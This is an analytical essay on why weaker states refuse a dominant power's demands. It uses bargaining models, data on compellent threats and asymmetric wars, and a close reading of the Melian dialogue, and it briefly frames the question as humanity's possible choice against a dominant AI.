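# Why weaker states fight hopeless wars rather than capitulate, and whether humanity would do the same against a dominant AI

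## Why fighting a hopeless war is a puzzle

Weaker states sometimes refuse a far stronger enemy's demands and fight a war they have almost no chance of winning. Iraq did so in February 1991. Its army had occupied Kuwait the previous August, and a US-led coalition had been bombing that army for weeks when President George H. W. Bush gave Saddam Hussein forty-eight hours to withdraw. Leaving that fast would have meant abandoning the army's heavy weapons. Saddam was willing to leave on a slower timetable he had worked out with Soviet diplomats, but he refused Bush's terms and faced a ground war with what Haun, in *Coercion, Survival, and War*, calls a "slim chance of victory". The coalition drove his army out of Kuwait in a few days.

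The puzzle is why a weaker state fights a war it will probably lose instead of accepting the stronger state's terms. It will probably lose what is in dispute either way, and if it fights, it will probably lose a war as well. Allen and Fordham (2011) point out in *From Melos to Baghdad* that most bargaining models of war imply that two sides who know how the fighting would end should negotiate, yet relatively weak states often refuse dominant powers' demands. The same question arises about a possible conflict between humanity and a dominant AI, meaning one AI system, or several acting together, that would probably win. Whether people would accept its terms depends partly on which of the motives behind past refusals would still apply.

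Four historical cases show weaker states choosing between fighting and giving in. In 416 BC the small island of Melos refused to submit to Athens. The Athenians killed the men, sold the women and children into slavery and colonized the island, according to Zenpundit's *Thucydides Roundtable, Book IV*. As Sechser recounts in *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, Finland rejected Soviet demands for territory and bases in 1939, fought the invasion that followed (the Winter War) for more than three months, and ended up ceding more land than the Soviets had first asked for. Denmark's government gave in within hours of the German invasion of April 1940. Japan fought on into August 1945, when it had no realistic prospect of winning.

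### Capitulation, hopelessness and hindsight

Capitulation means accepting a stronger enemy's demands, before or during a war, while still able to fight. Being able to fight matters because a garrison that has run out of food and ammunition has little choice left. *Strategic Surrender* (Amrine, 1958), a review of RAND researcher Paul Kecskemeti's book of the same title, reports a similar definition, in which the winner and loser agree to skip a last round of fighting and the loser gives up its remaining ability to fight.

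A hopeless war is one that the weaker side was very unlikely to win, judging by the information available at the time. The outcome alone does not show whether a war was hopeless, since states can lose wars they had a fair chance of winning and survive hopeless ones.

Ukraine shows how hard it can be to judge whether a war is hopeless. In February 2022 Russia had about five times Ukraine's material capabilities on a widely used index, and most analysts predicted a quick Russian victory (Debs 2024, *Assurance and Self-Assurance under Power Imbalance*). Experts gave Kyiv less than a week, according to Lawfare's *Revising, or Rejecting, ‘Reasonable Prospect of Success’ in Just Wars?*, and foreign leaders urged President Volodymyr Zelensky to leave. The attack on Kyiv failed, and more than four years into the war Ukraine was still a sovereign state (Ranjan 2026, *Reversal of Thucydides’ Maxim*).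 By the analysts' estimates the war was hopeless on the day it began, but they seem to have doubted the Ukrainians' willingness to fight, which Ukrainians were better placed to judge. "Information available at the time" has to include what the weaker side knew about itself, so Ukraine is at best a doubtful example of a hopeless war.

Just war theory has a related threshold, the "reasonable prospect of success" condition. Lang's *Against the Odds* considers this condition in the case of Ukraine's resistance. The condition bears on whether a state may fight, which is a separate question from why states do fight when their prospects are poor.

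### War as a costly lottery

Scholars used to explain war mainly by the motives for it. The modern approach, as IGCC (2025) describes it, treats war as a failure of bargaining and looks for what kept the two sides from settling. Its central text, James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), starts from the fact that both sides suffer losses in war. Once a war is over, both would have been better off agreeing to the same result without fighting. Leaders know this beforehand, so a good explanation of war must show what stopped them from reaching that agreement.

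He illustrates this with a quarrel over $100. Two people can split the money by agreement, or each can pay $20 to fight for all of it with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 on average to each of them (half of $100, less $20). Both therefore do better with any split that gives each of them more than $30.

The same reasoning applies when a strong state makes a compellent threat against a weak one, which is a demand that the weaker state change something, backed by a threat of force. Sechser models this as an ultimatum. The target already owns the thing in dispute, the coercer makes a demand, and the target either yields or fights a winner-take-all war.

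Let the whole disputed good be worth 1 to the weaker state, and let losing all of it be worth 0. If war comes, the weaker state wins with probability p and keeps everything, or loses and keeps nothing. Either way it pays a cost c for having fought. War is therefore worth

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 − c = p − c.

The stronger state demands a share d of the good. Conceding leaves the weaker state with 1 − d, so it should concede whenever

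1 − d ≥ p − c.

In a hopeless war, the weaker state's chance of winning, p, might be 0.05, and the harm it suffers from fighting, c, might be 0.20, a fifth of the harm of losing the whole good. War is then worth 0.05 − 0.20 = −0.15 to the weaker state, while handing over everything is worth 0. On this simple model, the weaker state therefore surrenders to any demand, however large.

Strictly, this happens because c is larger than p, not just because p is low. Fearon's cost term measures the damage of war relative to the value of the stakes, so a state that cares a great deal about the stakes has a small c. If c falls to 0.02, war is worth 0.03, and the state should refuse a demand for everything but still agree to give up 97 percent. Caring a great deal about the stakes therefore explains resistance only to total or nearly total demands.

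If the stronger side also loses 0.20 by fighting, its war is worth 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75, and it should prefer any settlement that gives it more than that. Every demand between 0.75 and 1 leaves both sides better off than fighting, and these settlements make up the bargaining range. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, stresses that even a state that is certain to lose may therefore be able to keep something, because it can still inflict losses on the winner. According to Amrine, Kecskemeti found this in practice when France surrendered in 1940. France salvaged partial sovereignty, and Germany avoided a time-consuming final campaign. Baliga and Sjöström (2024), in *Causes of War*, cite a harsher bargain from 238 BC, in which Carthage avoided a war by giving Rome Sardinia and 1,200 talents.

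A lopsided balance of power moves this range toward the stronger side's ideal outcome, but both sides still prefer some settlement to war. Debs notes that the standard model therefore attributes the danger of war to shifts in power over time, not to imbalance itself. Yet unequal states do fight, as in Debs's examples of the Soviet Union and Finland in 1939, the United States and Japan in 1941, and the United States and Iraq in 1990 and 2003. In each pair, the stronger state had at least three times the capabilities of the weaker, and in one pair it had 77 times.

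### Why the usual repairs are not enough

Fearon's result needs three assumptions. Both sides must know that there is some true probability that each would win. Neither side can enjoy gambling with the stakes. And the disputed good must be divisible, or the sides must be able to compensate for an uneven split with money or concessions elsewhere. Fearon thinks this last assumption usually holds, though he grants that few people would have proposed settling a dispute over the Spanish throne by alternating kings.

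Relaxing the second or third assumption can explain a war between equals, but it does little to explain a hopeless one. If the weaker state's cost of fighting, c, exceeds its chance of winning, p, it does better by giving up the whole good than by fighting, even if the good can't be divided. The same is true of a state that likes to gamble, as long as c still exceeds p.

Much the same goes for one of the two mechanisms that Fearon himself defends, private information combined with reasons to misrepresent it. Leaders know things about their own strength and determination that the enemy does not, and they have reasons to bluff, so the enemy discounts what they say. In 1904 most European observers agreed with Russia's leaders that Russia would almost certainly beat Japan. The Japanese chief of staff, who had far better intelligence about both armies than the Russians did, put Japan's chances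 at fifty-fifty. A coercer who misjudges its target like this may demand too much and provoke a war. But if the target's p really is below its c, and the target knows it, then it does better to concede everything than to fight, so even the largest demand should not lead to war.

Fearon's other mechanism is the commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side cannot credibly promise to keep it. It applies directly to weak states, though it too requires more than it first seems to.

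### Which term changes

An explanation of a hopeless war has to identify something that changes the weaker side's own calculation. Each of the main candidate explanations involves a different part of that calculation, and the figures used above (p = 0.05, c = 0.20) show how large the change must be.

The first possible explanation is that a state's leaders overestimate p, their chance of victory. The overestimate would have to be large, because they would prefer war to giving up everything only if they believed p was above 0.20. To refuse a demand for half the good, they would have to believe it was above 0.70.

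Weaker states may instead doubt the threat, since refusing a bluff would let them keep everything without a fight. If the enemy demands half of the disputed good, the weaker state does better to refuse as long as it thinks the chance of an attack is below about 43 percent. If the enemy demands all of it, the threshold is about 87 percent. Such doubt can explain why a state rejects an ultimatum, but not why it keeps fighting once the invasion has begun.

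The weaker side may also fear that the stronger side will not deliver the promised 1 − d, and will come back for the rest. By itself this lowers the value of conceding to 0 at worst, which is still better than the −0.15 expected from fighting. For fighting to be the better choice, the weaker side must fear something worse than losing the disputed good, such as massacre or enslavement. Suppose it will suffer such a fate if it concedes or loses the war, but not if it wins. Fighting becomes the better choice once that fate is more than four times as great a loss as losing the good alone, because a 5 percent chance of escaping it is then worth more than the 0.20 lost to the war itself. Conceding can also weaken the state for the next conflict, if it gives up a fortified border or an army.

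A leader decides whether to fight, while soldiers and civilians suffer most of the losses. The reasoning so far ignores this by treating the state as one person. Fearon sets aside cases in which leaders escape most of the losses in his article, although he considers them very important in practice, and Slantchev observes that a ruler may gamble on war to avoid removal from office. Such a ruler cares about regime survival, which means the ruling group's hold on power and not the survival of the state or its people. If settling would remove him from power and he bears only a tenth of the war's losses, war is worth 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.03 to him and settlement is worth nothing, so he fights even though his country would be better off if he didn't.

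Finally, submitting may itself leave the weaker side worse off by some amount s, so that conceding is worth 1 − d − s. People may value not submitting for its own sake or for the standing it gives them with others, and both motives are usually called honor. Baliga and Sjöström accept that pride or ideology can rule out any compromise, but leave such cases out of their survey. If the stronger side demands everything, war is the better choice for the weaker side once s exceeds 0.15. This holds only if the loss comes from yielding rather than from being defeated. If defeat after a fight were as shameful as surrender without one, fighting would spare the weaker side the shame only if it won, which would happen one time in twenty.

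## How often weaker states resist, and how often they win

If war is a gamble that harms both sides, a state with almost no chance of winning should give in to any demand. But states openly threatened with force by a bigger military spender give in fully only a little more than a third of the time. The weaker side also wins lopsided wars more often than one might expect. Both findings are somewhat misleading because of how researchers chose and counted the cases.

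### How often threats fail

Sechser (2011), in *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001*, collected 210 compellent threats. He required an explicit demand for a material change, so the target had to act to comply. He therefore excluded the 1996 dispute in which Greece and Turkey took turns planting flags on the islet of Imia and warning each other off, because each side had already taken what it claimed and the other could comply by doing nothing. He also excluded threats made during a war, threats against rebels or terrorists, and hints without a stated demand. He included probable bluffs, and threats from leaders who may have meant to attack whatever the answer, because the target often could not tell at the time which threats were sincere.

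Sechser counts a threat as successful if the target voluntarily meets the main substance of the demand. Of the 210 threats, 87 succeeded, or 41 percent. The failures include cases in which the target met only some of the demands. Some challengers later got what they wanted by force, as the US-led coalition did in Kuwait, and he records those outcomes separately.

More powerful challengers did not do better:

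| Challenger's position | Threats | Full compliance | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outspent the target militarily | 163 | 59 | 36% |
| Did not outspend the target | 47 | 28 | 60% |
| Had nuclear weapons, target had none | 33 | 6 | 18% |
| No such nuclear advantage | 177 | 81 | 46% |
| Made a show of force | 162 | 81 | 50% |
| Made no show of force | 48 | 6 | 13% |

Of the six successes by nuclear states against non-nuclear ones, only the Soviet threat to France during the 1956 Suez crisis plausibly invoked nuclear weapons. Sechser warns that simple comparisons like these cannot replace an analysis that controls for other factors. The comparisons are also of little use for judging very unequal pairs, because a state that spends slightly more than its target is in the same row as one that spends fifty times as much.

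Haun's count comes closer to the contests at issue here. It covers the 30 crises between 1950 and 2011 in which the United States threatened or used force against a much weaker state. In 23 of them the United States tried coercion, which for Haun includes limited force, such as an air raid, as well as threats. In the other seven it chose brute force, trying to take what it wanted without the target's cooperation. Targets resisted coercion in about half of the 23 cases, and about half of those, roughly six, were settled only by war. Purely verbal threats did worse, failing in 13 of 19 attempts. Their 32 percent success rate is close to the 36 percent for Sechser's bigger spenders.

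The United States was more responsible than the target for some of these failures. Haun also counts coercion as a failure when the United States gave up on it and turned to brute force, as it did in five of the twelve cases since the Cold War. In January 1991 the White House worried that Saddam Hussein might comply, because his best troops would then have survived. In 2003 President George W. Bush was counting on Iraq to refuse, which would justify a war he had already decided on. Haun attributes many other failures to demands that threatened the survival of the target state or its rulers.

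### What the refusals have in common

Allen and Fordham tested four explanations for resistance to a more powerful state. Two come from Fearon's theory. The weaker state may not believe the threat, or it may expect guerrilla fighting to do enough damage that an occupier would rather leave. In the second case the stronger state has a commitment problem, because its threat to take and keep the prize isn't believable. The weaker state's chance of success, p, then depends on outlasting an occupier, which may be much easier than stopping an invasion.

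The other two explanations do not assume that the state acts as one rational person. A state may especially value its sovereignty and territory, or its institutions may make it hard to adopt the policies the stronger state demands.

Allen and Fordham tested these ideas on two standard datasets, Militarized Interstate Disputes (MID) and International Crisis Behavior (ICB). The results suggested that doubts about threats and the special value states place on sovereignty and territory are important reasons why weaker states resist.

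Sechser's figures fit the finding about doubted threats, since challengers that mobilized troops or held conspicuous maneuvers succeeded four times as often as those that did not. Challengers that mobilize may also be more determined, so these displays may explain only part of the difference. Doubt also ends when the invasion begins, so a state that keeps fighting after that may have another reason, such as a special attachment to sovereignty.

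Neither dataset was built to study threats. MID includes airspace violations and shots exchanged between border guards, where no government demanded anything. By Sechser's count, only 124 of MID's 1,881 disputes from 1918 to 2001 and 117 of ICB's 435 crises match a compellent threat on his own list. Any study that uses these datasets, including Allen and Fordham's, has to separate refused demands from other conflicts.

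### Why stronger states meet more refusals

The pattern more likely arises because stronger states ask for more, rather than because their strength makes their threats less frightening.

Sechser's bargaining model shows how this could work. If a coercer knew exactly how much war would harm the target, it would demand as much as the target was willing to give up, and no more. Every threat would then succeed, whatever the balance of power. Targets sometimes refuse when the coercer has to guess. Suppose the target may be either tough, meaning it minds the harm of war less, or soft. The coercer can make a modest demand that either kind would accept, or a bold one that only a soft target would accept.

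In the first case, two states are evenly matched, so the target has a 50 percent chance of winning. Whatever the outcome, fighting would lose it 0.10 if it is tough and 0.20 if it is soft. A tough target therefore expects 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40 from war and will give up at most 0.60 to avoid it, while a soft one will give up as much as 0.70. If the coercer would lose 0.20 by fighting, it expects 0.30 from war. Demanding 0.70 instead of 0.60 risks that war, and is worthwhile only if the chance that the target is tough is below 25 percent.

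If the coercer is stronger, the target's chance of winning falls to 40 percent, its cost of war doubles to 0.20 if it is tough or 0.40 if it is not, and the coercer's cost halves to 0.10. The modest demand becomes 0.80, and the bold demand is for everything. War is worth 0.50 to the coercer, so it does better on average with the bold demand as long as the chance of a tough target is below 40 percent.

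If one target in three is tough, the evenly matched coercer asks for 0.60 and always gets it. The stronger coercer asks for everything and one target in three fights, but it still averages 0.83, compared with 0.80 if it asked for less. A coercer in a strong bargaining position can therefore have a high failure rate.

This would explain the low success rate of bigger spenders, but it does not explain hopeless wars, in which even a tough target would do better to hand over everything. Large demands may still matter in such wars because they are more likely to include something the weaker side values in a way the model leaves out, such as its independence.

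Challengers that do not outspend their targets also choose when to make threats. A state that threatens a stronger one presumably has some reason to expect success, which would help explain the 60 percent in the table. Similarly, *The Paradox of Power Asymmetry* (2017) reports that dissatisfied weaker states are more likely to start a dispute with the dominant power when it is already fighting a war.

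The other selection effect is that many concessions never enter the record. A government that knows what its powerful neighbor wants may give way before anyone threatens it. Sechser points out that MID and ICB may miss some of the most successful threats, because a target that complies at once leaves no crisis to record. They may also miss threats that the target ignored, which would make threats look more successful than they are. His own list covers both kinds better, but it includes only explicit demands backed by a threat of force, so it omits concessions made before any threat.

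Nobody knows how many such concessions there are, but counting just one for each of the 163 recorded threats by bigger spenders would raise the compliance rate from 36 to 68 percent. The recorded targets are also unusual because they had let matters reach an open threat. Even among them, giving in was common. In 1939 the Soviet Union threatened Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. Only Finland fought, so a list of famous last stands would leave out the other three.

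### How often the weaker side wins

Arreguín-Toft's *How the Weak Win Wars* (2001), the best-known count of lopsided wars, found that weak actors won nearly 30 percent of those fought between 1800 and 1998.

To decide which wars were lopsided, he multiplies each side's population by the size of its armed forces. He halves the stronger side's result, on the grounds that strong states have commitments elsewhere, and includes the war if that side is still at least five times ahead. That requires a ratio of ten to one before the halving, which sounds steeper than it is because two ratios are multiplied together. A state with 3.2 times as many people and 3.2 times as many soldiers as its enemy qualifies. In 1965 the United States had about ten times North Vietnam's population and ten times its armed forces, which made it 49 times as strong on this measure.

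His appendix lists 197 wars, 57 of which the stronger side did not win. The weaker side won fewer than 57, because that count includes stalemates and wars that were still going on. The stronger side also did worse over time. It failed to win 4 of the 32 listed wars that began before 1850, and 23 of the 44 that began in 1950 or later and have a recorded outcome.

Most of those 23 were wars fought by anticolonial, separatist or other rebel movements, as in Algeria, Mozambique and Eritrea, rather than by states refusing another state's demands. Rebels face a different choice from a government that has been given an ultimatum, and they may have less to lose.

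Population and army size can also be a poor guide to a side's chances. Japan's victory over Russia in 1904–05 is on the list as a win for the weaker side, although Japan's chief of staff had thought the odds were even. Haun found a roughly similar rate in crises between states, where the United States failed to achieve its core aims in 10 of his 30 cases. But some of those crises never became wars, so they show that a weak state can frustrate a strong one, not that it can beat it in battle.

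### Why strong states lose

Andrew Mack argued in a 1975 article, "Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars", that strong states lose because they care less about the outcome. In Arreguín-Toft's summary of the argument, only the weaker side is fighting for its survival. When the war goes badly or takes too long, the stronger side's public, or rival elites if it is authoritarian, push its leaders to stop. On this account, the gap in resolve grows with the gap in power. Mack applied this to Vietnam, where American public opinion eventually forced a withdrawal.

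Arreguín-Toft objects that strong states often care a great deal about winning. In 1899 Britain went to war with two tiny Boer republics in southern Africa because it believed its empire depended on the sea route to India around the Cape. Mack's theory also does not explain why some lopsided wars last long enough for the public to tire of them while others end quickly. And if the gap in power determines the gap in resolve, it is unclear why weaker sides now win more often than they used to against enemies with the same advantage in power.

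His own explanation is that the result depends on how the two sides' strategies match. A direct strategy aims to destroy or block the enemy's armed forces. An indirect strategy mainly targets the enemy's will to fight. The weaker side does this through guerrilla warfare, and the stronger side through what he calls barbarism, chiefly attacks on civilians. If both sides fight directly, or both fight indirectly, nothing offsets the stronger side's advantage, so it should win quickly. If one fights directly and the other indirectly, the war should drag on until the stronger side gives up.

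The averages fit this. Strong actors won 76 percent of wars when the two sides' approaches matched, and weak actors won 63 percent when they differed. Wars in which the approaches differed also lasted longer, an average of 4.9 years compared with 2.7.

However, the 63 percent figure comes from only 22 wars that the appendix lists as having differing approaches. The weaker side avoided defeat in 14 of those, but also in 35 wars where the approaches matched and the theory predicts it would lose. The article is also inconsistent about Vietnam, which its text treats as a case of differing approaches and its appendix codes as a case of matching ones. Choosing the right strategy seems to improve a weak side's odds, but most of its successes must have another cause. The newer theory also relies on Mack's idea, since a long war helps the weaker side largely because people in the stronger state lose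 patience.

Guerrilla war can give a weaker state a reason to refuse terms even when its regular army has no chance, but the conditions for it are hard to meet. Guerrillas need a place to hide, such as mountains, jungle or a friendly border area, and a population that will supply them with food, recruits and information. They cannot protect their own homes, so how much their families suffer depends on the enemy's restraint.

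After the British captured the first Boer capital, Bloemfontein, in March 1900, the surviving Boer commanders were closely divided over whether to surrender. They chose guerrilla war in the end because they had faith in British civility. The British held Boer civilians in concentration camps, where as many as 28,000 women and children died, more than the combatant casualties of both sides combined. The Boers still lost the war. Guerrilla war may raise the weaker side's chance of winning (p), but it can also raise its losses from fighting (c), and against an enemy that wants to destroy the population, those losses may be more than any people can bear.

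### How many of these wars were hopeless

The 30 percent figure is an average that could come from a mixture of fairly even wars and nearly impossible ones, so it does not mean that weaker states win 30 percent of hopeless wars. A war with a 30 percent chance of victory isn't hopeless, and at the cost of fighting assumed earlier, 0.20, the weaker side should refuse a demand for everything.

The weaker side avoided defeat in 57 of the 196 wars with a recorded outcome. If its chance had been only 5 percent in each, it would have done so in about ten, so many of the wars must have offered much better odds. Assuming a 5 percent chance in the rest, these wars must make up roughly a quarter of the list even if the weaker side was certain to avoid defeat in them. If its odds in them were even, which is more realistic, they make up just over half.

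At least a quarter of these wars, and probably more, were therefore not hopeless, despite the gap in population and army size. The estimate is loose because it counts stalemates as successes and the list includes many rebellions. It also doesn't identify which wars were hopeless, and an adviser at the time would have struggled to tell too. But in up to three-quarters of the wars, the weaker side could still have been fighting with about a one-in-twenty chance of success, and neither inflated demands nor a good guerrilla strategy explains why it fought those.

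## Hope and misjudged odds: Melos

The simplest explanation for a hopeless war is that the people who chose it did not think it was hopeless. They overestimated their chance of winning, p, so fighting looked better than giving in. When the rulers of Melos defied Athens in 416 BC, they argued that they had a chance of winning. Thucydides reports their arguments and the Athenian replies in the Melian dialogue, a passage in *The Peloponnesian War*.

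### Three kinds of mistaken hope

A weaker side can misjudge its odds because each side has private information, such as how much food it has stored or how well its troops will fight. If the two sides pooled what they knew, they should arrive at the same odds, but neither can trust what the other says because both have the reasons to bluff that Fearon describes.

The disagreement has to be large before it rules out every settlement. With the earlier figures (a 5 percent chance for the weaker side, and a loss of 0.20 to each side from fighting), the stronger side will accept any deal that gives it at least 0.75 of the disputed good. The weaker side will give up as much as 1 − p + 0.20, where p is its own estimate of its chances. The two positions fail to overlap only if p is above 0.45. More generally, no settlement is possible when

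(weaker side's estimate of p) − (stronger side's estimate of p) > combined cost of war.

Forty percentage points is a large disagreement between well-informed leaders. But if the stronger side demands everything, a mistake of just over fifteen points is enough to cause a war.

The weaker side may instead expect an ally to rescue it. It can then agree with the enemy about their relative strength and still expect to survive, because it only has to hold out until help comes. Or it may believe in victory because it cannot bear the alternative.

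In a real case, leaders should behave differently depending on which of these explanations applies. Leaders with private information know something the enemy doesn't, and both sides should revise their estimates once the fighting shows what each can do. Leaders who count on an ally should be in contact with it, stall for time, and seek terms if it declines to help. Wishful thinkers keep finding new reasons for hope as the old ones fail.

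### What Athens demanded

Melos was a Spartan colony and the only significant island in the Aegean that Athens did not control. *The Humanitarian Aspect of the Melian Dialogue* (Bosworth, 2009) puts its population at perhaps 3,000. The Athenians and their allies landed about that many soldiers from 38 ships. Crawley's translation of Thucydides gives 3,420 men, and Charles Foster Smith's (1919) gives 3,020.

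Before doing any damage, the Athenian generals sent envoys to talk. The envoys refused to discuss who was in the right. They said justice counts only when neither side is much stronger than the other, and otherwise "the strong do what they can and the weak suffer what they must". Bosworth thinks readers usually take this too broadly, and that the Athenians meant states settle disputes by justice when both are under equal pressure to settle. Athens and Sparta were under such pressure when they made peace in 421 BC, but at Melos only the Melians were.

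Athens offered to let Melos keep its land if it became an ally and paid tribute. The Melians asked whether they could stay neutral, as friends of Athens and allies of neither side. The Athenians refused, saying that their subjects would take Melian friendship as a sign that Athens was weak and Melian hatred as a sign that it was strong. They added that it was especially important that a small island should not defy the masters of the sea.

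The Melians then argued that the attack would harm Athens, because every other neutral would see it and expect to be next. The Athenians answered that mainland cities felt too secure in their freedom to do much about it, and that the real danger came from independent islanders and resentful subjects. The Melians also warned that if Athens ever fell, it would need the fair treatment it was now denying to others. The Athenian envoys accepted that risk because they thought a rival imperial power such as Sparta would treat Athens less harshly than rebellious subjects would.

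That left Melos with only submission or war. Athens wanted to subdue Melos largely as an example to others, and a compromise would have weakened that example.

### Honor, luck, the gods and Sparta

The first reason the Melians gave for resisting was honor. They argued that if the Athenians took such risks to keep their empire, and their subjects took such risks to escape it, people who were still free would be cowards not to try everything before submitting. The Athenians replied that honor was at stake only in a contest between equals, whereas Melos was deciding whether to survive. They returned to honor at the end of the talks, warning that many people let the word "disgrace" lead them into a disaster they can see coming, and are more disgraced because the disaster was their own fault.

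The appeal to honor would stand even if the Melians were certain to lose. Their other arguments were all about the odds.

The Melians said that luck sometimes makes a war more even than the difference in numbers would imply, and that submitting would end their hopes at once while fighting would keep some alive. The Athenians replied that hope is a comfort for people with resources to spare, and that a state that bets everything on hope learns how unreliable it is only after being ruined.

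The Melians trusted that the gods would give them as much luck as the Athenians, because they were just men fighting unjust ones. The Athenians expected equal favor. They argued that, as far as anyone could tell, gods and men alike ruled wherever they had the power to, and that the Melians would do the same in their place.

Most of the rest of the debate was about Sparta. The Melians expected the Spartans to help their own colonists out of shame, if nothing else. The Athenians replied that in dealing with other peoples the Spartans were notorious for calling whatever suited them honorable. The Melians said that self-interest would then bring the Spartans, because Sparta would lose its friends' trust if it abandoned Melos. The Athenians answered that self-interest meant staying safe, and that the Spartans avoided danger. The Melians said that Melos was close to Spartan territory and that shared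 blood made it a reliable ally. The Athenians asked whether Sparta was likely to send an army to an island while Athens ruled the sea. The Melians replied that the sea was wide enough for ships to slip through, and that Sparta could also attack Athens's own land and its remaining allies. The Athenians said that they had never abandoned a siege out of fear of an attack elsewhere.

The envoys withdrew to let the Melians think it over. The Melians answered that they would not give up the freedom of a seven-hundred-year-old city in a moment. They said they would trust in the gods and the Spartans, and again offered a treaty of neutrality.

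The Melians had a specific hope of rescue, and they defended it much as wishful thinkers would. They cited shame, self-interest, distance, kinship and the size of the sea in turn as reasons Sparta would come, and never changed their conclusion. There is little sign that they were acting on private information. They must have known more about their walls and food stores than the Athenians did, but the Athenian envoys complained that they had not mentioned a single thing anyone could rely on. Either the Melians had no hidden strength, or they thought it wiser not to reveal it to an army about to besiege them.

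### The siege

The Athenians built a wall around the town, dividing the work among the allied contingents. Most of the army then went home and left a force to blockade Melos by land and sea. Bosworth estimates that even this force probably equaled the island's whole male population.

The Melians attacked at night, killed some of the besiegers and brought in grain and other supplies. That winter they captured another weakly guarded stretch of the siege wall. Athens sent reinforcements, who pressed the siege harder, and after someone inside the town turned traitor, the Melians surrendered unconditionally. The Athenians killed the men, enslaved the women and children and later sent 500 settlers. Within two years the comic playwright Aristophanes used "Melian hunger" as a byword for starvation.

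Thucydides mentions no Spartan attempt to help Melos. The Spartans did set out that winter to invade Argos, a rival city on the mainland, but turned back at the frontier because the omens from their sacrifices were unfavorable. Thucydides also mentions no Melian request for aid, which is surprising if the rulers were really counting on it, though he may have left it out.

### Who chose to fight

Melos was an oligarchy, and its rulers did not let the Athenian envoys speak to the people. Only the magistrates and "the few" met the envoys, in private. The envoys said they knew this was because the rulers feared that an unanswered speech would persuade the people.

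Bosworth agrees that the rulers limited the audience to the people most likely to refuse. He thinks some ordinary Melians would have favored giving in, and the later treachery is consistent with this but doesn't prove it. The closed meeting may also have had a more innocent reason. In 425 BC Spartan envoys had asked Athens to discuss peace terms in a small group because they felt more comfortable that way. Dozens of Melians were probably present anyway, enough for word of the offer to spread.

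The rulers had more to lose by submitting than ordinary Melians did. An undergraduate thesis by Hervey (2018), *Rationality, Realism, and the Melian Dialogue*, points out that most cities under Athenian rule became democracies. The Melian oligarchs could therefore expect to lose power even if Athens kept its word about their land. Ordinary Melians had no power to protect and just as much to lose from defeat, so refusing may have served the rulers' interests better than the people's. But the rulers were risking their own lives too, and the Athenians killed them along with the others. They must have had some hope of winning, or have thought that losing power was almost as bad as dying.

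### How far to trust the speeches

Thucydides was in exile at the time and did not hear the talks, which took place behind closed doors. Bosworth believes that a similar exchange did happen and that the Athenian envoys or generals passed on the gist, but he accepts that Thucydides gave it a more artificial and balanced form. Andrewes (1960), in *The Melian Dialogue and Perikles' Last Speech*, sees the dialogue mainly as Thucydides's own struggle to reconcile his admiration for the Athenian empire with his feeling that it was immoral. The nineteenth-century historian George Grote thought Thucydides had composed the dialogue for dramatic effect.

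This matters most for the charge of wishful thinking. Several cities had revolted against Athens a few years earlier, encouraged by the Spartan general Brasidas. Thucydides complains about them in his own voice, saying that people rely on careless hope for what they want and use reason only to reject what they don't. The Athenian envoys say almost the same about the Melians. Thucydides may therefore have portrayed the Melians as hopeful against all argument partly because he already believed that people think this way. The Melians' actions are better evidence. They rejected the terms, fought on into the winter and twice broke into the Athenian lines.

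Historians also dispute how neutral Melos was. Thucydides says Melos stayed out of the war until the Athenians plundered its land, and then became openly hostile. *Athens and Melos* recounts that Athens raided the island in 426 BC and demanded tribute the next year, although it did not control Melos. An inscription records a Melian gift of silver to Sparta's war fund, but historians disagree about whether the gift came before the raid or in response to it. If the gift came first, Melos was less neutral than it said and had a better claim on Spartan help.

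Melos posed little threat to Athens in 416 BC. Athens and Sparta were formally at peace, and *Athens and Melos* concludes that Athens attacked to expand its empire.

### Were the Melians foolish?

Whether the Melians should have fought depends on how bad submission would have been as well as on the odds. If a Melian values independence at 1, life as an Athenian subject at 0.5, and defeat followed by massacre at 0, he should fight only if he thinks the chance of success is better than even. If he also thinks there is an even chance that Athens would show mercy after a defeat and leave him no worse off than if he had submitted, he needs only a better than one in three chance of success.

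Hervey sorts scholars' explanations of the refusal, which differ mainly over these numbers. Richard Ned Lebow holds that life without independence was worth nothing to the Melians, so any chance at all was worth taking. Leo Strauss and Clifford Orwin think the Melians overestimated their chances because they believed the gods favor the just. Josiah Ober and Tomer Perry appeal to prospect theory, a psychological account of choice under risk in which people who face an almost certain loss will often gamble on a small chance of avoiding it altogether. Such people may know the odds, so this would not be a case of mistaken hope.

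Hervey rejects Lebow's view, arguing that the Melians must have valued their lives because they agreed to discuss their safety. This is weak evidence, since the Athenians had threatened to end the talks if the Melians discussed anything else. The Melians' surrender is stronger evidence against Lebow, although the treachery may have left them no choice.

Recent history gave the Melians little reason to expect a rescue. In 423 BC Scione, a city on a peninsula in northern Greece, had left the Athenian side and welcomed the Spartan general Brasidas. He took most of his Peloponnesian troops on another campaign, leaving 500 Peloponnesians and 300 local allies to defend Scione and its neighbor Mende. The peace treaty of 421 BC let the Athenians decide what to do with the citizens of Scione, and they killed the men and enslaved the women and children. Sparta could reach Scione more easily than an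 island, and had been at war with Athens when Scione revolted, whereas helping Melos would have meant breaking the peace.

The Melians had less clear evidence about Athens. The raid of 426 BC had been brief, and nothing had come of the demand for tribute, so they had defied Athens for ten years without much harm. But for the first half of that time Athens had been busy fighting Sparta, and now the two were at peace. Athens did not always massacre the people it defeated. It had let the survivors of Potidaea leave their city in 429 BC, and its generals had prevented a massacre at Mende. So the Melians could reasonably have hoped for mercy, even though Scione was the most recent warning.

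The Melians also had a famous precedent. In 480 BC the Greeks had beaten a Persian invasion that seemed far too large to resist, and Melos had sent two small warships. James (2024), in *Indicting the Athenians in the Melian dialogue*, accuses the Athenian envoys of hypocrisy for condemning a choice that Athenians boasted they had made themselves. He adds that Thucydides does not present the Melians' hope as obviously more far-fetched than the Athenians' had been. Bosworth thinks the two situations were nothing alike. The Athenians of 480 BC had the strongest navy in Greece, a network of allies and the option of moving elsewhere if they lost, while Melos had none of these. James may be right about the hypocrisy, but Bosworth has the better case on the odds.

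James also compares the envoys to a kidnapper who tells parents they ought to pay the ransom because children belong with their families. The advice may be sound, but the parents have good reason to resent it and to distrust the kidnapper. Athens would have belittled Sparta's willingness to help whether or not it believed this, so the Melians had reason to discount the envoys' opinions, but not what they already knew about Scione or the army camped on their island.

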